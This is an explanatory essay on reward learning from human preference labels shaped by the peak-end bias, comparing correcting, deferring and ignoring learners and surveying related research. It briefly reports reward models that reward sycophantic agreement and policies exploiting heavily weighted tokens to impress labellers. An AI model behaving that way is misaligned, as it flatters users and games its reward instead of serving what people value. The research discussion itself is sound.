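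Correcting and deferring learners can't recover the zero point of the reward from these comparisons. The weights in an average add up to one, so adding 5 to the reward of every discomfort level adds 5 to the value of every procedure, whatever its length, and no comparison changes. The shift doesn't affect a deferring learner's choices, because it compares procedures by the same averages. A correcting learner, however, counts the extra 5 at every step. It would give discomfort 4 a reward of +1 and prolong the procedure, as the ignoring learner does. A designer who wants to correct peak-end labels therefore has to supply the zero point from elsewhere, for example by setting both the absence of discomfort and the time after the procedure at zero, which gives discomfort 4 its true reward of −4.

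The table gives the change in each learner's objective, compared with stopping at once.

| Extra steps at discomfort 4 | Correcting | Deferring | Ignoring, with $r(4) = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | −8 | +2 | +4 |
| 10 | −40 | +2 | +20 |

The correcting learner stops immediately. The deferring learner adds one step and gains nothing from a second, so even a tiny time penalty will make it stop there. Without a penalty, one extra step and ten earn the same total reward, so the number of steps it adds depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. The ignoring learner continues to the limit, and would do so whether the reward was 0.8 or 0.02.

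The ignoring policy is the worst of the three on either view of what matters. It raises the patient's total discomfort from 15 to 55 compared with stopping, and it doesn't improve the memory compared with adding a single step, since the peak-end average is −6 in both cases. So someone who can't decide between correcting and deferring has no reason to choose ignoring as a compromise, at least in this example.

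With a deferring learner, once the patient has been through one moment at 8, more moments at 8 don't lower the learned reward as long as the procedure still ends on a 4. The series 2-5-8-8-8-4 has the same value as 2-5-8-4, so if the extra 8s saved the clinic a little money, a deferring agent that also counted money would add them. The learned reward also depends heavily on which moment counts as the last. If a quiet minute in the recovery room at discomfort 0 counts as part of the procedure, the peak-end average after 2-5-8 rises from −8 to −4. The correcting learner's objective is the same whether or not it includes that minute.

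### Correcting labels that already follow the sum

Correcting relies on the labeller following the peak-end rule. If the patient instead judges by total discomfort, the shorter procedure is ahead by 4, and the patient prefers it about 98% of the time.

A learner that assumes peak-end labels has to explain how an ending at 4 could make a procedure worse. If 4 were milder than 8, moving the end from 8 to 4 would have improved the average. The only remaining explanation is that discomfort 4 is worse than discomfort 8. In that case the 4 is both the worst and the last moment of the longer procedure, whose value is simply $r(4)$. As long as the 8 is the worst moment of the shorter one, the learner infers that

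$$r(8) - r(4) = 4.$$

The true gap is the same size in the opposite direction. The agent may still stop at once after 2-5-8, because its learned reward for another moment at 4 is very low. But given two procedures of equal length, one at a steady 4 and one at a steady 8, it will choose the 8. Correcting labels that needed no correction therefore makes severe discomfort look preferable to mild discomfort, which is a different error from the one caused by ignoring peak-end labels, where mild discomfort looked good.

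More varied data also reduce this error. If the designer adds an equal number of comparisons between a single moment at 4 and a single moment at 8, the learner ranks the two levels correctly again but estimates the gap between them as about 0.8 instead of 4. It would then be far too reluctant or far too willing to accept five steps at 4 to avoid one at 8, depending on where the designer sets the zero point.

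The risk is realistic because labellers may fall between the two rules, as people did when they chose between Ariely and Loewenstein's annoying sounds. A learner that assumes complete duration neglect would misinterpret such labellers' preferences.

A designer can at least test which label model predicts better. For a patient who judges by the sum, an added moment at 4 makes the procedure worse by 4 wherever it comes, so this patient prefers the longer procedure only about 2% of the time in each of the three pairs tabulated earlier. A peak-end patient prefers it 88%, 50% and 12% of the time. A few dozen labels of each pair would easily distinguish the two patients, though real labellers will seldom follow either rule exactly.

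### Making a peak-end value something an agent can maximise

No choice of rewards can make an ordinary sum match the peak-end average, because reordering the moments can change the average but not the sum. For example, the procedures 2-5-8 and 8-5-2 contain the same moments, so every possible reward function gives them the same sum and predicts that the patient will be indifferent, however much data it is trained on. Their peak-end averages are −8 and −5, and the patient prefers the second about 95% of the time.

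This is a practical problem for deferring, since standard reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise sums of rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Rewards of that kind are called *Markovian*. The usual remedy is to store the relevant history in the state. Here, that means keeping a running record of the worst moment so far,

$$m_t = \min(m_{t-1}, r_t),$$

and computing the peak-end value of the episode up to the present,

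$$V_t = w \, m_t + (1 - w)\, r_t .$$

At each step the agent receives the change $V_t - V_{t-1}$ as its reward, starting from $V_0 = 0$. The changes add up to the final peak-end value, so an algorithm built to maximise a sum of rewards can maximise it. For 2-5-8-4 with equal weights, the rewards are −2, −3, −3 and +2, which add up to −6. A fifth moment at 4 would earn a reward of 0. If episodes contain pleasant moments too, the state has to store the moment furthest from zero instead of the worst one.

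The policy needs access to the stored peak as well. An agent that observes only a current discomfort of 2 can't determine whether the 8 has already happened, so it can't predict whether a further moment at 4 would set a new peak.

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms discount later rewards, which can spoil the construction if the designer gives the whole peak-end value as a single reward when the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, a final reward of −6 is worth −4.37 from the start of a four-step procedure and −3.94 from the start of a five-step one, so the agent would prolong the procedure just to delay the penalty. Rewarding each step by the change in peak-end value avoids this, because the fifth step's reward is zero at any discount, although discounting still shrinks the benefit of a good ending relative to the harm done earlier.

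### Reward models that learn which moments count

The calculations so far assumed that the designer knows the weights. Several reward models instead learn them from data, and whether each model corrects or defers depends on whether the agent's objective also includes the weights.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, cite Kahneman's work as a reason to replace the plain sum. Their model is a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies current language models. It reads a whole segment and gives each step a reward $\hat r_t$ and a weight $w_t$. The Bradley-Terry formula then compares weighted sums:

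$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[\sum_t w_t^1 \hat r_t^1 - \sum_t w_t^0 \hat r_t^0\right]\right)} .$$

Because the weights depend on the entire segment, the model could put about half the weight on the worst moment and half on the last, which would approximate the peak-end rule. But Kim and colleagues train the policy using only the rewards $\hat r_t$. This is structurally a form of correcting, because the weights help explain the labels but are left out of the policy's objective.

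Removing the weights doesn't guarantee a corrected reward, because each $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything that has happened in the segment up to that step. The network could give a moment at 4 a higher reward after an 8 than after a 2, and the agent would then pursue the contrast. Because the weights add up to one, the reward also has no fixed zero point, so an agent's decision about when to stop would again depend on an arbitrary constant.

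On four maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained on this model's rewards scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for the standard sum and 59 for the benchmark's own reward. The researchers provided the human labels themselves. The standard model did much better with artificial labels that followed the sum exactly than with human ones, which suggests that the human labels departed from the sum, though not necessarily towards peaks and ends. In one example, the human labeller considered the direction the robot was heading, which the artificial labeller ignored.

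In the segments that Kim and colleagues examined, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. Those moments largely decided whether it would succeed. A labeller who focused on them may have been judging soundly, so a learned weight is not necessarily a bias just because the method removes it from the objective.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that weights learned only from labels of whole trajectories are hard to interpret. They take theirs from an expert demonstration instead. If a step lies at a distance $d_t$ from the most similar step in the demonstration, its weight is

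$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(-d_k/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the closest matches. The weights enter the label model, and the stated objective is an ordinary discounted sum, so this too is correcting in structure.

Gao and colleagues also appeal to Kahneman's finding that people judge by a few salient moments, but their formula doesn't identify those moments. It gives very little weight to a disastrous mistake, because a good demonstration contains nothing like it, whereas the peak-end rule would give the mistake a great deal. If the patient's labels followed the peak-end rule and the demonstration kept discomfort low, the formula would put most of the weight on the 2 and the least on the 8.

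The method worked well for assigning credit. With one demonstration and 100 preference labels, it succeeded at closing a box in 47% of attempts, compared with 1.6% for the standard sum and 0.8% for the Preference Transformer. The Preference Transformer also failed completely at a sweeping task, where the standard sum reached 40%. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kim and colleagues. They suggest that a couple of hundred labels may be too few to learn the weights reliably, which would seriously limit any attempt to discover a labeller's aggregation rule this way.

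With language models, the weights can apply to tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) changes a method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The weights stay in the objective, where they scale both each token's contribution to the reward and the penalty for moving away from the original model. This has the same structure as deferring, although the weights come from a network's attention and have no particular connection to peaks or endings. The paper gives high-weight tokens a stricter penalty because they dominate the reward, so exploiting them would raise it the most. A peak-end objective would have the same weakness because nearly all the incentive to impress the labeller would fall on two moments.

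*PrefO2O* (2026), a method for carrying preferences over from one setting to another, mixes two of the treatments by deferring within each stretch of behaviour and summing across stretches. Its reward model scores a whole segment at once, so a segment's score need not be a sum over its steps. During training, the reward at each step is the score of the most recent stretch, which is as long as a labelled segment, and the agent maximises the sum of these scores. Suppose the stretches are three steps long, the scores follow the peak-end rule, and the zero point is right. After 2-5-8, three further steps at 4 would earn −6, −6 and −4. The agent would therefore stop at once, as the correcting learner does, even though every score it adds up is a peak-end judgment. If it continued, the 8 would count against three successive stretches instead of one.

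*SP3O* (2026) gives extra weight to endings for a different reason. In its label model, people imagine how the policy they are watching would continue. A learner with this model could keep the reward for discomfort 4 at −4 and still explain the preference for 2-5-8-4, by inferring that the patient expects a much better future after a 4 than after an 8. That explanation would be good if the procedure were going to continue, but wrong if the patient knew it was over.

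*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) addresses the peak-end rule most directly. It builds on *multiple instance learning*, in which a model gets a label only for a whole collection of items and has to infer what each item contributed. Here the collection is a trajectory and the items are its steps. The network carries a hidden state from step to step, and the reward for each step depends on it. During training, the agent receives both the reward and the hidden state, much as the deferring learner above needed the running peak. Unlike that learner, the network has to learn what to store.

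They tested the models on five tasks with labels from programmed reward functions. In one task, the agent earns a reward for reaching a treasure only if it has first collected a key, and the observed state doesn't show whether it has the key. A model that added up independent rewards had a mean squared error of 7.8 when predicting the value of whole trajectories, compared with 0.4 for their best-performing design overall. Agents trained without access to the hidden information did poorly even when they received the true rewards. None of the tasks used peak-end labels or human labellers, so the results show that such networks can learn rewards that depend on history, but not that they would recover the peak-end rule from people's labels.

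An agent trained this way maximises the predicted human score, including any bias the hidden state has captured, so the method defers. Early and colleagues give the example of a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings and spends more of the budget on a few key moments. In a footnote, they leave to others the question of whether an agent should maximise rewards with or without such a bias, but add that the reward model has to include the bias either way.

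Deleting the hidden state from Early and colleagues' method wouldn't turn it into a method for correcting labels. In the treasure task, the hidden state records that the agent has the key, so deleting it would remove the reason for the reward. They point out that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden state describes something in the environment or in the evaluator's mind.

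## Why labels alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

The patient who prefers 2-5-8-4 to 2-5-8 in 88% of comparisons may care about her total discomfort but judge by the peak and the end when she looks back, so that her labels misreport what she cares about. Or she may care about the peak-end average itself, in which case her labels report it accurately. Both explanations can assign the same value to every moment. They then predict the same labels, because the label model doesn't include what she would want an agent to maximise. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two explanations after seeing her labels are

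$$\frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{labels})}{P(\text{preference} \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{error})}{P(\text{preference})} \times \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{preference})} = \frac{P(\text{error})}{P(\text{preference})},$$

because the second fraction is 1. A designer who starts with even odds will still have even odds after a million labels. Choosing the pairs more cleverly doesn't help, since the explanations agree about every pair that anyone could show her.

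Comparisons such as 2-2-8-4 against 8-8-8-4 can still test the label model, but correcting and deferring both use that model and differ only in the objective.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They consider a system that watches a person act and tries to infer what the person wants. They describe the person using a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and biases. They assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so a lack of data isn't the problem. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with this behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces it.

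"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first shows that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives. Whatever the system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

Researchers usually deal with this kind of underdetermination by preferring simpler explanations, and most of the paper is about why that fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Running the planner on the reward function yields the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

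- The person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each step, and never looks beyond the next action.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst available action.

If a person's behaviour fits pursuing a goal with certain biases, it also fits having the opposite goal and acting against it with the same biases. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner barely lengthens the program that describes them, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its negative.

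Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. A full description of someone's biases must include many numerical details, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what they will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person can give different answers when the order of the questions changes. A description that settles these matters contains information that the behaviour doesn't. These claims about simplicity all depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest description. But the mirror-image argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it shows that simplicity is not enough to identify the sensible pair.

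They conclude that the system needs a *normative assumption*, which is a belief, not derived from observation, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They see this as a case of Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how things ought to be.

### Four explanations of the same labels

Labelling is a behaviour, so the argument applies to the patient. The table lists four explanations of her labels. For each, it shows what an agent that accepted the explanation would do after 2-5-8, when the agent can stop or add up to ten moments at discomfort 4.

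| What she values | How her labels come about | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The least total discomfort | She judges by peak and end instead | Stops at once |
| The best peak-end average | She reports it accurately | Adds one moment |
| Nothing | She picks the better peak-end average out of habit | Anything |
| The most total discomfort | She judges by peak and end, then picks the episode she wants less | Adds all ten |

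All four predict that she picks the longer procedure 88% of the time. Her labels fit the last two perfectly, so we would reject those two only because of what we already know about people and pain.

The first explanation needs two rules, a sum for what she values and a peak-end average for how she judges, while the second needs only the peak-end average, so a preference for simplicity slightly favours deferring. This isn't much use, because it would favour deferring to any systematic error. It is always simpler to assume that people want whatever they choose. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model can predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

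Looking at how people reach their decisions might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. We could tell which from the procedure in her head if we knew what its parts stood for. In the patient's case, we would look for a running total of discomfort that a peak-end judgment later replaces. If Kahneman and colleagues are right that people judge a whole episode by a representative moment, there may be no such total. But the patient might still care about total discomfort, because people can care about quantities they never calculate, such as how much they spend in a year.

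### Do ordinary assumptions narrow the set enough?

One could object that people regularly work out what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and take it as evidence that people share normative assumptions. The question is then whether those assumptions are enough to distinguish error from preference in peak-end effects.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, state three assumptions of this kind. One is that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This rules out explanations in which the patient's way of judging changes from one comparison to the next. But it can't separate an error from a preference here, because she applies the same rule every time under both explanations.

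Another assumption is that people come close to doing what is best by their own standards. This excludes the perverse patient in the last row of the table. On a loose reading, it allows both serious explanations, because the sum and the peak-end average agree about many ordinary pairs, so someone who wanted the smallest sum but judged by the peak-end average would usually choose correctly. On a strict reading, it favours deferring, since the patient's labels are then correct apart from noise. But the strict reading assumes that she makes no systematic error, which is the point in dispute.

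The remaining assumption is that we know what people want in some tasks and can learn their biases there. Suppose people compare recordings of a video game in which, by agreement, only the total score matters, and their labels still follow the peak-end rule. That would be good evidence that they misjudge totals. A designer might then correct their labels of painful procedures in the same way, but this is justified only if people also want to minimise total discomfort. Someone could consistently hold that people misjudge total scores and that the worst moment and the ending are what matter in pain.

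Ordinary assumptions rule out absurd explanations of peak-end effects in labels, but they still allow the effects to be either a bias or a preference. Thoughtful people disagree about which they are, so no shared assumption settles the choice.

### Experiments with assumed and learned biases

Researchers have nevertheless had some success inferring preferences from biased behaviour, but in each case they had to decide in advance what counted as the preference.

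Evans and colleagues studied *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overweight immediate rewards, which leads people to abandon their plans. Their simulated people walk around a small grid looking for lunch. One heads for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in. Their model scores many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting by how well each explains the route. In one test, a person chose the donut shop twice and the café once. The model still assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, because temptation could explain the donut choices.

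Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. The researchers used such judgments as their standard of correctness, and they say finding an alternative is a priority. Their model also defines a preference as what someone would want without discounting. Someone who thinks people are entitled to care more about the present would say the same walks show a preference for donuts.

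Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead of assuming it. Their simulated demonstrators moved around randomly generated 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to model how the demonstrators planned, then used it to infer rewards from their behaviour. They measured how much true reward an agent could earn by planning with the inferred rewards. The table shows the averages across all types of demonstrator.

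| How the learner models the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumes noisy but otherwise good planning | 80% |
| Learns the planning from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns planning and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learns planning and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

Learning the bias did better than assuming the wrong one, but approximating the planner with a neural network reduced performance. For demonstrators who planned perfectly, the two main learning methods reached about 87% and 86%, whereas an exact model reached 98%.

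The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. That learner did not assume any connection between the demonstrators' behaviour and good planning, and its inferred rewards were almost worthless, yet it predicted behaviour best. With perfect planners in grids where the walls had moved, it predicted 72% of their actions, compared with 64% for the learner that started from a perfect planner. A designer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred worse rewards.

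*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tests how well a robot can infer the rewards of simulated people with duration neglect and other biases in small random environments. Its "Extremal" person represents duration neglect. At the extreme, this person ignores the sum of rewards along a path and aims for the highest single reward, which corresponds to the peak half of the peak-end rule but leaves out the end.

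If the robot wrongly assumed that people were rational apart from noise, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. If it knew the bias, it could do better than with a perfectly rational person. This held for seven of the eight kinds of bias tested, including the Extremal one, at a suitable strength and with enough data. The robot also did fairly well in many cases when it knew the kind of bias but not its strength. Drivers merging into traffic show why a bias can help. A far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not she likes speed, so watching her reveals nothing about that preference, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed enough will try to overtake, which reveals it.

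These results suggest that a roughly correct peak-end label model may be good enough. They don't support correcting over deferring, because Chan and colleagues decided that the Extremal person's true goal was the sum. A simulated person who really wanted the highest peak would behave identically. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because checking an inference about real people requires finding out their true rewards, and a mistaken assumption about their biases would make the estimate of those rewards wrong too.

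How wrong can the label model be before the inferred reward becomes useless? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that, in the worst case, a tiny error is enough. For any dataset of continuous actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is almost exactly what the learner assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is artificial, because this person deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition, they obtain a reassuring bound:

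$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right].$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $\pi^*$ is the person's actual behaviour, and $\tilde\pi$ is the behaviour that the learner's model predicts. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two behaviours differ, and $c$ comes from the smoothness condition, which requires, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further won't make that action more likely again. Under this condition, improving the human model lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues report that small modelling errors also did little damage in their experiments, some of which used demonstrations by real people.

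The bound can't determine whether the patient's labels reflect an error or a preference. Both explanations predict the same labels, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between them is zero, and the bound correctly implies that they assign the same value to each moment. But the agent stops the procedure under one explanation and continues it under the other, because they differ in how they combine the moments, which isn't one of the parameters in $\theta$. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the true reward if the learner had the right human model, and they treat cases where it wouldn't as a separate problem.

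### What work from 2026 adds

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar impossibility for biased perception in *From Observation to Intervention*. Their user repeatedly chooses between slot machines, and an observer sees the choices but not the payouts. If a machine pays out half the time, and the user registers 80% of wins correctly but mistakes 10% of losses for wins, the user perceives a win 45% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5). This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose machine pays out 45% of the time, so the observer cannot tell them apart, however many choices it sees.

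The observer can sometimes solve this problem by intervening. If it forces a machine to lose many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the losses away and keeps playing. But this test relies on the bias growing with the user's confidence, and it can fail for a fixed distortion. If the user never mistakes a loss for a win, forced losses look the same to both kinds of user. The peak-end rule seems closer to a fixed distortion, since it doesn't depend on what the person already believes. The patient's case is also harder in one respect. An observer who could see the slot machines' payouts could compare them with the user's choices, but the reward learner already sees every moment of the procedure and still can't tell whether she is making an error.

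*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still learning to get what they want. It guarantees that an observer can learn such a person's reward under some models of how the person improves, and shows that no such guarantee is possible under others. If labellers put less weight on peaks and ends as they gained experience, a designer might treat their later labels as more accurate. That would again assume that experience moves people towards what they value, rather than training them to add up the moments of an experience.

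A different kind of label can sometimes solve an identification problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that estimates both how good a response is and how much that quality varies. The paper proves that comparisons can't determine both quantities, because multiplying them by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Adding labels for whether a single response clears each of two absolute thresholds determines both, because different values of the quantities predict different threshold labels. But if the patient rated each procedure against a threshold instead of comparing procedures, she could still apply the peak-end rule, and her ratings would fit both explanations.

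Most methods use one value, for all labels, of the parameter that sets how reliably labels follow the reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies it in response to suspected bias and reports better reward learning even when detection is imperfect. Whoever builds the detector has to decide what counts as a bias, and that decision is the normative assumption. Treating a systematic tendency as noise can also backfire. If the designer halved the parameter for the patient's comparison of 2-5-8-4 with 2-5-8, a learner that fits a sum would have to give discomfort 4 a reward of +4 instead of +2, because an 88% preference from a less reliable labeller implies a bigger difference in reward. Only other, more trusted labels could lower that estimate.

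In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to audit labels for the effects of the labeller's condition. They worry that people who label distressing material for long periods may start to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from people in such a state, and the state raises the probability of preferring a certain answer by $\delta$, the overall preference for that answer rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a 50% preference becomes 53%, which raises the fitted reward difference by about 0.12.

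Adding more labellers won't remove a shift they all share. Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they look. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together, these raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are hypothetical, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that such shifts occur in preference data. They propose looking for labels that drift during a session or with exposure to upsetting material.

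That kind of audit needs a comparison group, such as the same people when they are rested. There is no obvious comparison group for the peak-end rule, because people follow it in ordinary conditions. Even when an audit finds a difference between tired and rested labellers, someone has to decide which of them to believe. Most people would choose the rested ones. Similarly, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how labellers' preference for answers that agree with the user produces a reward for agreement, and few would defend that reward as what users really want. The normative assumption in these cases is so widely shared that it is easy to overlook, whereas any such assumption about peak-end effects is controversial.

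### Where the assumption enters

Correcting for peak-end effects builds a normative assumption into the objective. The designer decides that an episode is worth the sum of its moments, so a label that departs from the sum counts as mistaken. The labels provide the relative values of the moments, but they don't justify adding those values up. The justification has to come from arguments such as Fredrickson and Kahneman's about daily injections. The designer also has to supply the zero point of the scale. Ignoring peak-end effects relies on the same assumption about value and adds a false model of the labels.

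A designer who defers to the labels assumes that a person's judgment of a whole episode determines how good the episode was for them. Deferring can look neutral despite this assumption, because the designer uses the labeller's own rule throughout. The assumption is a mild version of the pair in which people want exactly what they do.

A designer who defers also has to choose which judgment to defer to. Ariely and Loewenstein's participants gave duration much more weight when they chose between annoying sounds than when they rated them. Ratings might leave out something people care about, or choosing might draw their attention to something they don't care much about. Collecting more labels of either kind won't show whether the ratings or the choices express what these people value.

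## The case that peak-end judgments are mistakes

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues argue that the sum of its moments is the right measure of an episode, and that people who choose by peak and end are making a mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How an outcome feels can differ from how strongly people choose it, and researchers can measure both.
2. For some outcomes, how they feel is the right measure of how good they are.
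3. The value of a longer experience of this kind is the sum of its moments.
4. People who choose from memory sometimes pick the experience with the worse sum, for no other good reason, and are therefore making a mistake.

### Choosing and experiencing

Besides instant, remembered and total utility, the first premise relies on *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in someone's decisions. Economists infer it from choices, and most of them came to use "utility" only in this sense. They thought nobody could measure feelings, and that choices revealed everything worth knowing about feelings anyway, because rational people who want to feel good will choose what feels best.

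Kahneman and colleagues answer with the example of a patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, but the other shocks him when he removes the toast, and he gasps and pulls his hand away. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him, even though one hurts him. A reward learner trained only on his choices would assign both the same reward.

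People with ordinary memories are in a milder version of the same position. When they decide whether to repeat an experience, they can consult only their memory of it. If the memory misrepresents how the experience felt, their choices will misrepresent it too.

In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) doubts there is much evidence of a gap between choice and experience outside the laboratory. One study he cites compared the choices of British households with their reported well-being and found that most people's decisions were consistent with maximising that well-being. But people surveyed about their well-being usually give an overall judgment, not a record of each moment, so choices and reports could agree because both neglect duration. The argument also requires only that choice and experience differ in some cases.

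### From moments to a total

The third premise rests on a theorem. A *utility profile* records the instant utility of an episode at each point in time, and Kahneman and colleagues propose three axioms for ranking profiles by total utility:

- *Neutral concatenation*: adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
- *Monotonicity in instant utility*: making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
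- *Monotonicity in total utility*: if an episode has two parts, replacing one part with a better one makes the whole episode better.

Given a technical continuity condition, the axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by

$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\, dt ,$$

where $u(t)$ is the instant utility at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $v$ is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value 0. With separate time steps, the integral becomes a sum. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that we can read this total either as a standard for people's judgments, much as grammar is a standard for speech, or as the quantity that a benevolent planner would maximise. A correcting learner treats it in the second way.

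The first two axioms imply temporal monotonicity. Adding a neutral moment to a procedure with discomfort levels 2-5-8 gives 2-5-8-0. The first axiom implies that the two are equally good. The second implies that 2-5-8-0 is at least as good as 2-5-8-4, because its last moment feels better and the rest is the same. So 2-5-8-4 can't be better than 2-5-8.

The peak-end average satisfies the second axiom, because easing a painful moment never worsens the peak or the end. It violates the first, since a neutral moment at the end of 2-5-8 raises the average. Anyone who defends the preference for 2-5-8-4 on the basis of the peak-end rule therefore has to believe that an interval in which the patient feels nothing good or bad can make a painful procedure better. That is hard to accept if the interval really is neutral. (If she enjoys the relief, it isn't.)

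Neutral concatenation also requires a stable zero point. Mitrouchev objects that people adapt. Someone who becomes rich enough to eat caviar, for example, may stop enjoying tuna. Kahneman and colleagues compare this with a person who puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a pail of warmer water. Eventually both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral can vary, but the neutral feeling is the same. This is a good reply if the data are reports of feelings, but it helps less if a learner observes only people's circumstances, which correspond to the water temperature.

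Only the third axiom rules out judging a painful episode by its worst moment alone. Someone who judges this way satisfies the first two axioms, because neutral moments make no difference to them and easing a moment never makes the episode worse. Yet they ignore duration completely, so they think an hour at discomfort 8 is no worse than a minute. They violate the third axiom, which requires 2 followed by 8 to be better than 5 followed by 8, because a moment at 2 is better than a moment at 5. They are indifferent between the two episodes, since both peak at 8. The objection to judging by the peak alone therefore needs the third axiom, which is more controversial than the two fairly modest axioms that are enough to object to giving endings extra weight.

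The theorem allows the function $v$ to give intense moments a great deal of weight. Suppose the badness of a moment is the cube of its discomfort rating. Then 2-5-8 has a total badness of 8 + 125 + 512 = 645, and the peak accounts for 79% of it. The extra moment in 2-5-8-4 still adds 64. Someone who cares mainly about the worst pain can therefore accept the theorem, as long as they agree that more pain is worse.

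Kahneman and colleagues eliminate $v$ with the further axiom that adding the same amount of instant utility to two profiles, over equally long periods, never changes their ranking. The total is then the integral of instant utility. This assumes that the scale of instant utility already correctly represents the sizes of differences between feelings.

A designer who corrects peak-end labels has to find such a scale, as well as the zero point discussed earlier. If badness equals the discomfort rating, one step at 8 is better than five steps at 4 (8 against 20). If badness is the cube of the rating, the five milder steps are better (320 against 512). Labels that ignore duration can't show how much extra time at 4 is worth accepting to avoid a step at 8. The gaps that a peak-end label model recovers describe how a labeller averages intensities. Using them in a sum assumes that they also describe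 trade-offs between intensity and time.

Ignoring trade-offs between intensity and duration can make an experience seem good when it is bad overall. Suppose an hour of intense pleasure, at +9, is followed by ten hours of mild discomfort, each at −1. The sum is −1, but the peak-end average is +4. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that this kind of duration neglect is one reason some addicts do not regret their addiction.

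### Would people stand by the choice?

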